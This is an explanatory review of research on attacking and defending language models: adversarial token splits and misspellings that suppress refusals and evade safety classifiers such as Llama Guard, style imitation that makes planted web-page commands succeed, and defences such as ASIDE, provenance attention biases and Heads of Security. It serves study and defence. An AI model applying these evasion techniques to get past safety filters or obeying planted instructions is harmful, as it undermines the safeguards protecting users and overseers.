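Most language models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The vocabulary starts with single bytes or characters. A program then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in a collection of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so a given text always produces the same tokens, which make up its standard split.

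*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin". Llama 3's tokenizer splits the word into "p" and "enguin", but the vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so the same word can reach the network as entirely different tokens. A seven-letter word can be cut in six places, which gives up to 2⁶ = 64 ways to split it, though a split is valid only if all its pieces are in the vocabulary. The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, whereas a vision transformer cuts every image along the same grid.

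A model trains almost entirely on words split in the standard way, so its training data may never include "peng" followed by "uin". It can handle an unseen pair like this only by generalizing from the same fragments in other places, such as rare words and misspellings.

### How much ability survives

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the text split into tokens in non-standard ways. The table shows the average share of its original score that each model kept.

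| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate how much ability models keep, because a model can score points on multiple-choice tests by guessing. On one set of science questions, OLMo 2's score fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random splits. It kept about half its score, but only about 28% of its margin over guessing if each question has four options.

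Non-standard splits helped on some tasks. Llama 3.1 normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Much of language models' tolerance for unusual token splits comes from instruction tuning. Models without it recovered some of the meaning of text split into characters, but treated the text as misspelled and continued in the same style, producing phrases such as "I aam glade". Instruction tuning trains a model to answer a message rather than continue it, so the apparent misspellings no longer carry over into the answer.

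### Do refusals weaken more than ability?

Geh and colleagues searched for the ways of splitting harmful requests into tokens that would make a model most likely to agree, without changing the text. They scored answers from 0 for a refusal or a useless reply to 1 for a fully useful one. On a standard set of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.02 to 0.28 for Llama 3, 0.15 for Gemma 2, and 0.21 for OLMo 2. GCG, which adds text to the request, scored lower on Llama 3 (0.07) and OLMo 2 (0.04) and slightly higher on Gemma 2 (0.17).

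In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) investigated why this works. They trained two simple classifiers on OLMo 2 7B's internal activity for prompts with standard splits. One separated harmful prompts from harmless ones and served as a measure of the refusal signal. The other identified the topic of a harmful prompt, where always guessing the most common topic would score 35%.

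| Split of the harmful request | Unsafe answers | Refusal signal present | Topic identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random | 22.8% | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Found by search | 40.0% | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splits weakened both signals. The search then cut the refusal signal by a further 29 points but did not weaken the topic signal any further. An attacker can therefore find splits that suppress refusal while the model still represents the topic of the request. Random splits alone don't clearly hurt refusals more than ability, since they also cut OLMo 2's benchmark score by about a quarter.

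The attack seems to leave the refusal mechanism intact. Wolf and colleagues took 80 attacked prompts that OLMo 2 had answered unsafely and added the missing refusal signal to the model's internal activity. Unsafe answers fell to 5.0%, compared with 92.5% when they added a random signal of the same strength.

Geh and colleagues suggest that the cause is the difference in scale between the two stages of training. Pretraining uses so much text that the model learns to connect many of a word's possible fragments with its meaning. Safety training uses far less text, so refusals stay tied to the standard splits.

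### Who can choose the split?

This attack requires direct control over the tokens, which is possible with downloadable models and with services that accept token IDs as input. A service that accepts only text applies its own tokenizer, which restores the standard split and blocks the attack.

A service that accepts tokens could do the same by turning them back into text and tokenizing it again. This takes very little computation, but Geh and colleagues note that it can lose information, because different tokens sometimes stand for the same string. They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's. The loss could matter to a developer who chose particular tokens deliberately, though the result would still be a standard split.

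Restoring the standard split into tokens doesn't protect against misspellings, because changing the text changes its standard split. When Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request, OLMo 2's rate of unsafe answers rose from zero to 19.5%. An attacker can make these changes by typing, so exploiting the underlying weakness doesn't require access to the tokens.

### Randomizing the split

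A defender can also randomize how a prompt is split into tokens. This may spoil attacks such as GCG, which precisely tune a string of added tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested this defense by randomly skipping some of the tokenizer's merges in each prompt. The later results suggest that this is risky in a model that hasn't trained on such splits. The model would lose some ability on every request, including harmless ones, and random splits alone made OLMo 2 answer 22.8% of harmful requests. The loss of ability would also differ between users, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that tolerance for unusual splits varies by language.

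Random splits work better as training data. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 94% on standard splits but only 6.1% on splits chosen to mislead it. After fine-tuning on random splits, it scored 69.6% under the same kind of attack, with no loss of accuracy on standard splits and no extra computation when answering.

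Wolf and colleagues applied the idea to refusals. They showed OLMo 2 each training prompt in eight random splits and trained it to respond as the original model did to the standard split. When they then searched for new adversarial splits against the trained model, the attack succeeded on 2.0% of harmful requests, down from 40.0%. The refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful stayed at about 7%. Training on harmless requests alone lowered the attack's success rate only to 31.5%. With coarser random splits, which added about 28% more tokens instead of more than tripling the number, the attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time.

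It also matters which part of the text has random splits. If the model must predict randomly split text, it has to guess the split as well as the words. For a text *X* with a split *T* drawn at random from a distribution *q*, Wolf and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(T)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[-\log P(X)]+\mathbb{E}\big[H(q(\cdot\mid X))\big]$$

where *H* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the split. If every text had eight equally likely splits, the loss could never fall below the loss for the text itself plus log 8, or about 2.1. Splitting only the prompt adds no such penalty, because the model doesn't have to predict the prompt. In their tests, a model trained on heavily randomized prompts and answers produced non-standard tokens 42% of the time. Models that had trained with random splits only in the prompt did so less than 0.1% of the time.

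The training also protected against misspellings, although it included none. With eight characters replaced, the trained models gave unsafe answers at most 1.0% of the time. But all versions of the method lost some benchmark accuracy, and part of the gain was a shift in vulnerability. The version that matched the original model's output probabilities made two of the three models more vulnerable to BEAST, an attack that adds tokens to the request. The version that matched the network's internal activity at the end of the prompt lowered the success of both attacks on all three models, but lost the most accuracy on the two smaller ones.

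### Filters with a different tokenizer

Developers often place a small classifier in front of a language model to catch harmful requests or injected instructions. If the classifier has its own tokenizer, the two models receive the same text split into different pieces. A slight misspelling can break a word that signals an attack into fragments the classifier has not learned to recognize, while the larger model still understands the word. Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, so an attacker who knows the classifier's family can often predict whether a misspelling will get past it.

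A safety filter can still miss harmful requests when it shares a tokenizer with the model it protects. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, uses the same tokenizer as Llama 3. When Geh and colleagues passed it the token sequences they had found for Llama 3, the share of harmful requests it missed rose from 3.3% to 16.2%. A filter that received the request as text would have split it the standard way, so a separate tokenizer can help against manipulated splits, even though misspellings can exploit the difference between the two tokenizers.

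Developers have started to treat the filter's tokenizer as part of the defence. Meta changed the tokenization in a small prompt-injection classifier to resist manipulated spaces and fragmented tokens, according to its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes flagging prompts with unusually few characters per token, because text in a cipher or other disguise breaks into many short tokens. This check takes almost no computation, but it may also flag harmless text that was rare in the tokenizer's training data, since that text breaks into short tokens too.

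### Tokens that the model hardly knows

Developers usually build the tokenizer before the model and from different text. The vocabulary can therefore contain strings common in the tokenizer's data but almost absent from the model's. The weights for such a token stay close to their random starting values, and including it in a prompt can make the model produce nonsense. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) studied 7,895 of these tokens from ten models, three of them commercial.

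An attacker can trigger such a token with text alone if the tokenizer's ordinary rules produce it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) warns that these tokens could help attackers get around a model's safeguards by pushing the model outside its training data. This risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed. The problem is fairly easy to fix. Developers can find these tokens automatically and remove them, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting them into other tokens without changing the model's weights.

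### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary of word pieces. Changing one letter of an English word changes one byte, whereas the same typo can replace all of a subword model's tokens for that word. *ByT5* (2021), an early byte-level model based on the multilingual model mT5, lost less accuracy than mT5 under every kind of spelling noise tested.

Text contains several times as many bytes as subword tokens, which makes byte-level models slow. Newer designs group the bytes before the main network processes them. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) introduced BLT, which starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. H-Net, introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns the group boundaries together with the rest of the network.

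BLT allows one of the better controlled comparisons, because its developers also trained a subword model on the same data with the same amount of computation. They tested both models on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a passage, and then added noise such as missing letters, repeated letters and random capitals.

| Model (8 billion weights) | Training data | Clean text | Noisy text |
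|---|---|---|---|
| Subword model | 1 trillion tokens | 79.1% | 56.9% |
| BLT | the same | 80.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (subword) | 16 trillion tokens | 80.7% | 64.3% |

BLT, a byte-level model, lost 16 points to noise, while a subword model with equal training lost 22. But Llama 3.1 matched BLT after training on 16 times as much text, so more data can make up for the tokenizer's disadvantage. The H-Net experiments also matched data and computation, and all their byte-level models were more robust to noise than the subword transformer.

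Training on noisy text does not always close the gap between subword and byte-level models. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) fine-tuned a subword model and a byte-level model derived from it on such text. On text with spaces between all the letters, the subword model's score was still 46.6% after ten passes through the data, while the byte-level model's score rose from 48.8% to 56.1%.

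*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte-level models consistently struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and in performance on clean text, although BLT is an exception. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a subword model solved 32.9% of programming problems and a byte-level model solved 26.2%. When the researchers altered the prompts, for instance by changing the spacing, the subword model solved 14.9% and the byte-level model solved 18.7%. A third model, trained mostly on tokenized text but able to read bytes, solved 32.9% of the original problems and 19.1% of the altered ones, so developers may not have to choose between accuracy and robustness to noise.

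### Spelling noise is not an attacker

H-Net's developers describe their noisy passages as "adversarial text inputs", but they applied fixed kinds of noise and did not search for the changes that would most harm each model. Changes found by a search can do far more damage than random ones, as in the earlier example of an image's pixels, so robustness to typos is weak evidence of robustness to a search.

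Researchers appear not to have published a test that gives a byte-level model and a subword model the same training, including safety training, and then searches for the worst input to each. Such a test is feasible. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) describes two models with 350 million weights, trained on the same data in the same order with the same recipe, though it compares how well they predict text, not how well they resist attack. It also shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. The subword model was clearly better at predicting code, but the byte-level model looked better when the test used passages longer than those the subword model had trained on.

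It is hard to predict whether byte-level models such as BLT and H-Net resist attacks that search for adversarial text better than models with tokenizers do. An attacker who adds text to a prompt has only 256 possible values for each byte, compared with 128,000 possible tokens in Llama 3, but needs several bytes to write what one token can contain. The attacker can still change the text so that BLT or H-Net groups its bytes differently.

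### A cause or a convenient route?

Tokenization directly causes the failures on non-standard splits, since the text stays the same and only the tokens change. A model that reads bytes one by one can't fail in this way, because a given string of bytes can be split into single bytes in only one way. Tokenization also causes some of the damage from misspellings, as the matched comparison with BLT shows.

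But attacks that use these splits also exploit a weakness in the training. Consistency training cut the attack's success rate on OLMo 2 from 40.0% to 2.0% without changing the tokenizer or the architecture, so the tokenizer makes the failure possible but not inevitable. Removing the tokenizer also would not stop the many jailbreaks that rephrase a request or hide it inside another task, using ordinary words in their standard splits.

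## Can a model be built to tell instructions from data?

A new tokenizer would not stop prompt injection. Planted instructions work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable mark of which is which. Designers have tried adding such a mark to the numbers that represent each token. In simple tests, models then followed fewer planted instructions, but the best-studied version left an agent almost unable to use its tools.

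### One stream of tokens

A language model begins by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of numbers looked up in a table. The table has one entry per token, so "send" enters the network as the same numbers whether the user typed it or a stranger put it in an email. The network also receives each token's position, but this does not identify who wrote the token.

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares language models to old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Callers could manipulate the network by whistling into the phone, until a new standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel. Language models have no separate channel for instructions. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, current models "simply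 do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data".

Developers label the text with special tokens called role tags, which mark where the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and tool output begin and end. Developers also train the model to obey the user and to treat tool output, such as a web page, as information. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they mark, and their effect depends entirely on what the model has learned about them.

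### Style outweighs the tags

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags, so any difference in activity had to come from the tags. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the tag from this activity, and applied it to real conversations.

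One was a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when Ye and colleagues removed all the tags, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The probe had learned only from tags but responded to writing style, which suggests that the network represents tags and style in much the same way.

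The result held for other models and roles. Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool output, which imitates a typical prompt injection. In four models, the probe still assigned a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

These scores also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 trials, a web page contained the same command to upload a secret file, but the surrounding text varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group where the probe rated the command least like user text, and in 70% in the group where it rated the command most like user text. In a separate test, the planted text imitated a model's reasoning, and rewriting the same argument in a neutral style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

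This is strong evidence that style influences what a model obeys, but the tags could still affect the model's internal activity. A probe reads one pattern of activity, and the source of the text could be represented in another. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained a different classifier to separate instructions from data in ordinary models. It became reliable after several layers, even though half the data fields contained instructions, so it could not have relied on wording alone. It may have used position, since the data came after the instruction. Information about the source seems to be available inside the network, but models rely on it too little.

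Providers can stop outsiders from forging the tags by splitting any typed imitation into ordinary tokens, but an attacker can still imitate a style. In an online account of their work, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist text that imitates their own reasoning. The researchers believe these models have learned not to rely on reasoning that sounds unfamiliar, but still don't correctly identify where it came from.

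### An argument that perfect prevention is impossible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee protection while instructions and data share one set of embeddings. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, *u* the untrusted text, and *Y*(*s*‖*u*) the model's probabilities for its possible actions. Π picks out the actions that need authority, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or saving something to memory. Perfect prevention then means that

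$$u\equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi\,Y(s\,\|\,u)=\Pi\,Y(s\,\|\,u')$$

where *u* ≡ *u*′ means that the two texts have the same meaning. Adding meaningless characters to an email, for example, must never change which tools the model calls.

The argument applies to models that process trusted and untrusted text together, have no unforgeable record of where each piece of text came from, and base decisions such as tool calls on that shared processing. It has three steps.

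The first concerns how well anything inside the model could identify the source of a piece of text. If trusted text produces internal representations with distribution *P* and untrusted text produces them with distribution *Q*, even the best possible classifier makes errors at the rate

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big)$$

Total variation distance (TV) ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The embeddings of instructions and data must overlap because the same words appear in both. For deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and support this assumption with measurements on one model.

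Next, they point out that attention carries untrusted text into the computation behind the model's decisions. A useful model can't avoid this, since it has to read an email to summarize it. Finally, training covers a finite number of wordings, but a single meaning can be worded in a practically unlimited number of ways, so correct decisions on the wordings in training don't guarantee correct decisions on the rest.

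The last step of Pant and colleagues' proof shows that finite training can't guarantee how a model will respond to a new wording. They conclude that the model's decision will change for some wording, but this doesn't follow, because a model may respond correctly to wordings it has never seen. The same lack of a guarantee applies to adversarially trained image classifiers, though not to certified ones.

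Their definition is also an odd fit for prompt injection, because a model could satisfy it while obeying every planted instruction, however worded. If rewording an instruction changed the probability of a tool call by one in a million, the model would violate the definition even if it never obeyed a planted instruction in practice.

The result therefore places little limit on practical robustness, and Pant and colleagues say they do not consider all defences equally ineffective. In their test, two models refused the harmful request under all five kinds of injection, although the planted text changed how they phrased their answers. Training alone can also help. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as banking and email while attackers plant instructions in the text its tools return. A fine-tuning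 method called SecAlign, which leaves the embeddings shared, cut attack success from 23.8% to 2.2%, though these attacks were not adapted to the defence.

Pant and colleagues exempt designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block attention between them, or let an outside program authorize tool calls. They also count ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues' embedding defence, as the kind of separation they argue is needed. That seems too generous, because although ASIDE labels each token by source, planted text can still influence the model's decisions through attention, and training still determines how the network uses the label.

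### Two ways to label an embedding

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which Tong Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a learned list of numbers to each embedding according to the token's role. ASIDE instead leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and changes every pair in the same way:

$$(x_1,\,x_2)\;\mapsto\;(-x_2,\,x_1)$$

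Suppose the first two numbers for "send" are (0.6, 0.2). In an instruction they stay the same, but in an email they become (−0.2, 0.6). The new pair has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it, since 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0. If ISE had learned the offset (0.1, −0.3) for data, it would instead change (0.6, 0.2) to (0.7, −0.1).

The rotation is fixed, so it adds no weights to train. It also preserves the distances between the embeddings of data tokens. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees on one model, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

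The application, not the model, determines which tokens to rotate. An email program can mark every incoming message as data, and nothing a sender writes can undo that. But the application has to identify in advance which text is only data. Shilov and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as installing a software package, require an agent to follow instructions from an outside source.

### The same fine-tuning for every design

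To isolate the effect of the embeddings, Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of each of six models with 7 to 13 billion weights: a standard version, one with ISE and one with ASIDE. They started from models that had learned only to predict text, and trained every version on the same set of about 51,800 instructions with answers, which contained no attacks. They searched the same range of training settings for each version. The standard version also had special tokens around the data and a written explanation of which part was instructions and which was data, so the baseline was not artificially weak.

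The first test, SEP, measures instruction–data separation, which is a model's ability to act on authorized instructions and only process other text. It inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised the score of every model tested, by between 12.3 points for Llama 2 7B and 44.1 points for Mistral 7B. ISE gave no consistent improvement.

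The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models. In the indirect attacks, the planted instruction is in a document. In the direct attacks, the user tries to make the model break the developer's rules, and the test treats the user's message as data.

| Benchmark | Attack | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | indirect | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | indirect | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
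| StruQ, instruction after the data | indirect | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, instruction before and after the data | indirect | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
| TensorTrust | direct | 45.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | direct | 56.1% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| Purple | direct | 73.1% | 75.4% | 70.3% |
| RuLES | direct | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

The improvement on BIPIA's text tasks is convincing because it appeared in all six models. The drop from 45.0% to 36.0% on StruQ, however, came almost entirely from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the average for the other four models fell by less than a point. The standard Qwen3's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Mistral may have resisted planted instructions partly because it followed fewer instructions of any kind. On SEP's measure of how often a model carries out instructions, its score fell from 45.0% to 25.3%.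 Zverev and colleagues think this measure is unreliable, since Mistral's answers scored slightly better on another test of usefulness.

On RuLES, which tests whether models keep to simple rules, average attack success was unchanged, but it rose from 66.0% to 78.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell by about five points for both Qwen3 and Mistral. Labelling a message as data doesn't consistently help when the model still has to respond to it.

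### Does the rotation cause the improvement?

An intervention on the trained models suggests that it does. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 SEP examples with an instruction planted in the data and removed the rotation from only the planted tokens' embeddings, as if those tokens were part of the instructions. The weights and the text stayed the same, but the model followed the planted instruction almost twice as often.

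Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B help explain this. Zverev and colleagues identified a pattern of activity that distinguishes instructions from other text. In the standard version, 39% of the planted tokens showed this pattern, compared with 15% in the ASIDE version. With either ASIDE or ISE, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the standard model's level for ISE but stayed higher for ASIDE.

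Attacks still succeeded 36.0% of the time on one StruQ test when each token's source was perfectly labeled at the first layer. The network can follow a planted instruction even with exact information about a token's source, so uncertainty about the source explains only some of the failures.

The benchmarks used attacks prepared in advance. An attacker can't remove the rotation, but one with access to the weights could search for text that works despite it. Defences for image classifiers often failed once attackers adapted to them, and Zverev and colleagues did not report this kind of search. They also tested only single exchanges, whereas an agent may call many tools in a row.

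### Why did an agent lose its tools?

Shilov and colleagues, who include three of ASIDE's designers, applied the method to gpt-oss-20b. On AgentDojo without any attack, the ASIDE version completed 9 of 95 tasks. In 79 of the 95, the model never obtained any output from a tool. In one, it wrote that it was fetching a to-do list and then stopped. When the team added attacks, no planted instruction succeeded, but an agent that can hardly use its tools would also struggle to carry out an attacker's instructions.

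Shilov and colleagues tried eight versions, with different training data, training methods and rules for which text to rotate, and none completed more than 10.5% of the tasks. One comparison helps separate the effect of the training data from that of the rotation. The training data in the table are the same kind of single-exchange examples that Zverev and colleagues used, but with new answers that include reasoning. The add-on weights are small extra matrices that Shilov and colleagues trained while freezing the original weights.

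| Weights trained | Rotation | AgentDojo tasks completed | Planted SEP instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | off | 63.2% | 71.3% |
| Add-on weights | off | 64.2% | 80.0% |
| Add-on weights | on | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| All weights | on | 9.5% | 8.7% |

Training on these narrow examples did no harm to tool use with the rotation off, but the same kind of training on the same data reduced completed tasks from 64.2% to 8.4% with it on, so the data alone can't explain the loss. Part of the rotated version's apparent security gain is also misleading, because almost a quarter of its answers on SEP were missing or ran to the length limit.

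But the rotation can't have directly caused most of the failures either. Shilov and colleagues rotated only text from outside, and in 79 of the 95 tasks, the model whose weights were all trained failed before any such text arrived. Its changed weights must have caused those failures. A plausible explanation is that the network had to change a great deal to read rotated text, and nothing in the training examples preserved its ability to call tools. The models in the original experiments had no prior instruction training, so they had fewer abilities to lose.

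Other results fit this explanation. Shilov and colleagues tested the ASIDE model with the whole prompt marked as trusted, so no text was rotated. It almost matched the original model on hard multiple-choice questions (71.7% against 72.0%). When five worked examples preceded each question, a format missing from its training, it scored 52.1% and the original 68.3%. SecAlign, which involves no rotation, fell to 59.4% on the same test. SecAlign's score on AgentDojo also fell to 6.3% with a high learning rate, although training was unstable at that setting. By contrast, a defence that trained only a small set of controls on attention preserved nearly all of the model's ability to use tools after similarly narrow training.

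The ASIDE model also had trouble reading the rotated text. When Shilov and colleagues gave it emails to summarize, some containing attacks, 1.0% of its summaries covered the relevant messages, compared with 96.1% for the original model. One summary combined real phrases from the emails with invented requests. This could be another result of narrow training, or it could mean that fine-tuning can't fully adapt a network trained on unrotated text to the rotation.

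To find out, researchers could train all the weights in two copies of a model on long conversations with tool calls, rotating the tool output in only one copy. Shilov and colleagues did not train all the weights of an unrotated version, and their training data contained no conversations of this kind. If the rotated copy still misread emails, the design would be at fault. If it no longer misread them, researchers could test whether it still resisted planted instructions, including ones an attacker had adapted to the rotation.

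## Does limiting attention to untrusted text stop prompt injection?

ASIDE labels each token's source, but a planted instruction can still influence the model's decisions through attention. Two designs from autumn 2026 use source labels to reduce the model's attention to untrusted text. The better-tested design stopped most black-box attacks without disabling the model's tools. Attackers with access to the weights could still break it, but they needed about three times the usual computation.

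### What a bias does to attention

Attention gives each token a score *s*, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares of the total. A designer can multiply a token's weight by a gate *g* between 0 and 1, which is the same as adding a bias of log *g* to its score before the softmax:

$$w_j=\frac{g_j\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_k g_k\,e^{s_k}}=\frac{e^{s_j+\log g_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+\log g_k}}$$

If a model attends to one trusted and one untrusted token with equal scores, each receives half the attention. A gate of 0.1 on the untrusted token reduces its share to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

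An attacker can raise the untrusted token's share again. A gate of 0.1 has the same effect as lowering the token's score by about 2.3, since log 0.1 is about −2.3, so planted text that raises the score by 2.3 restores the even split. Ten untrusted tokens with the original score also restore it, because their reduced weights add up to that of the one trusted token. A gate of zero would prevent this, but then the model couldn't read the untrusted text at all. The impossibility argument of Pant and colleagues exempts designs that block attention between trusted and untrusted text, but a gate above zero only weakens that attention.

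### Provenance-Aware Transformers

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) gives every token one of four labels: operator's instructions, model's own output, user's input and other trusted content, or untrusted content. Like ISE, it adds a learned vector for the label to each token's embedding. It also adds a four-by-four table of attention biases, shared by all layers and heads, with one entry for each pairing of the attending token's label and the label of the token it attends to.

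The second stage of training starts with attention biases that are strongly negative where the model's own tokens or trusted text attend to untrusted text, and zero elsewhere. The bias on trusted text blocks a planted instruction from reaching the model's own tokens indirectly, through a later trusted passage that attends to it.

The first stage uses about 105,000 ordinary examples, including conversations, mathematics and code, so that the model relearns general tasks with the new parts in place. The second uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain a planted instruction that the model must ignore. Skipping the first stage barely changed attack success but made the answers much worse. Without that stage, an automated judge preferred Llama 3 8B's answers to the original model's 28.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% after both stages.

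Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a baseline on the same data without the labels or biases. The table gives attack success rates. SEP comes from the same source as the second-stage training data, while the other three tests contain unfamiliar tasks and attacks.

| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuning only | With labels and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SEP | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
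| Llama 3 8B, PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B, DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, SEP | 43.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B, PI-Attack | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B, DataSentinel | 51.7% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, Math-Tutor | 35.9% | 1.5% | 0% |

Fine-tuning alone removed most of the vulnerability, and the new architecture had an advantage only on the unfamiliar tests. Within the modified model, however, nearly all the resistance comes from the biases. When Zhang and colleagues set them to zero in the modified Llama after training, attack success rose to between 67.6% and 89.7%, far above the original model's rates. Apparently, because the model was trained with the biases in place, it did not learn to resist planted instructions without them.

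### Who tells the model where the attack is?

These results depend on which tokens have the untrusted label. Zhang and colleagues built their second-stage examples by inserting an instruction into a document, then labelling that instruction as untrusted and the rest of the document as trusted. The SEP test examples come from the same process. A deployed system could not label text this way without already knowing which sentence was the attack, in which case it could delete that sentence.

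The labels also make the comparison with the baseline unfair, because only the modified model's input identified the planted sentence.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that real applications label all outside content as untrusted unless there is a structural reason to trust it. They acknowledge that the model would then suppress legitimate content as strongly as an attack. They do not specify how they labelled the three unfamiliar tests, and for those tests they report how often attacks succeeded but not how often the model did the intended task. If they labelled whole documents as untrusted, a model that could no longer read them would also have a 0% attack success rate. Their test of usefulness doesn't rule this out, because it consists of 805 general requests, not tasks that depend on untrusted documents.

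*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes models that ignore untrusted text from models that read it safely. In one task, the model must list the universities named in a document, which contains a planted question asking where Stanford University is. A model that obeys the planted text answers the question, one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

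On this benchmark, SecAlign reduced the share of planted questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 49.1% to 0.7%. The model ignored 26.1% of the questions, up from 7.7%, and treated 67.0% as data, up from 50.2%. Another defence, DefensiveTokens, was almost as secure, but with it the model ignored 53.7% of the planted questions. The two defences would have looked nearly the same if judged only by attack success rate. Hermon and colleagues did not test a design that limits attention, although such designs especially need this kind of test.

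### A separate gate for every attention head

Heads of Security, the defence that Shilov and colleagues compared with ASIDE, uses labels that an application can supply. In most of their tests, they label all tool output as untrusted, including its harmless parts. For a web-browsing agent, they label anything that site users can write as untrusted and the fixed parts of the page as trusted.

A transformer layer contains many attention heads, which compute attention separately and often specialize. Heads of Security learns separate gates for each head. A head that picks up instructions can therefore turn away from tool output while a head that retrieves facts continues to read it. If token *i* has label $c_i$ and attends to token *j* with label $c_j$, its attention weight follows

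$$w_{ij}\;\propto\;\sigma\big(g_{c_i,c_j}\big)\,e^{s_{ij}}$$

where σ turns the learned number *g* into a gate between 0 and 1. There are three labels: trusted, untrusted, and a third for the tokens that format the conversation. Training leaves all the original weights alone and adjusts only the gates, which amount to 18,432 numbers in gpt-oss-20b and 46,080 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The training recipe comes from SecAlign++, an updated version of SecAlign. Each training example contains a user's request, a planted instruction and an answer to each. Training makes the model favour the answer to the user's request. SecAlign does this by training add-on weights, 38 million for gpt-oss-20b and 349 million for Llama.

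### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Adaptive attacks have defeated most earlier language-model defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences and defeated all of them, most with attack success rates above 90%. For one of them, a SecAlign model, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

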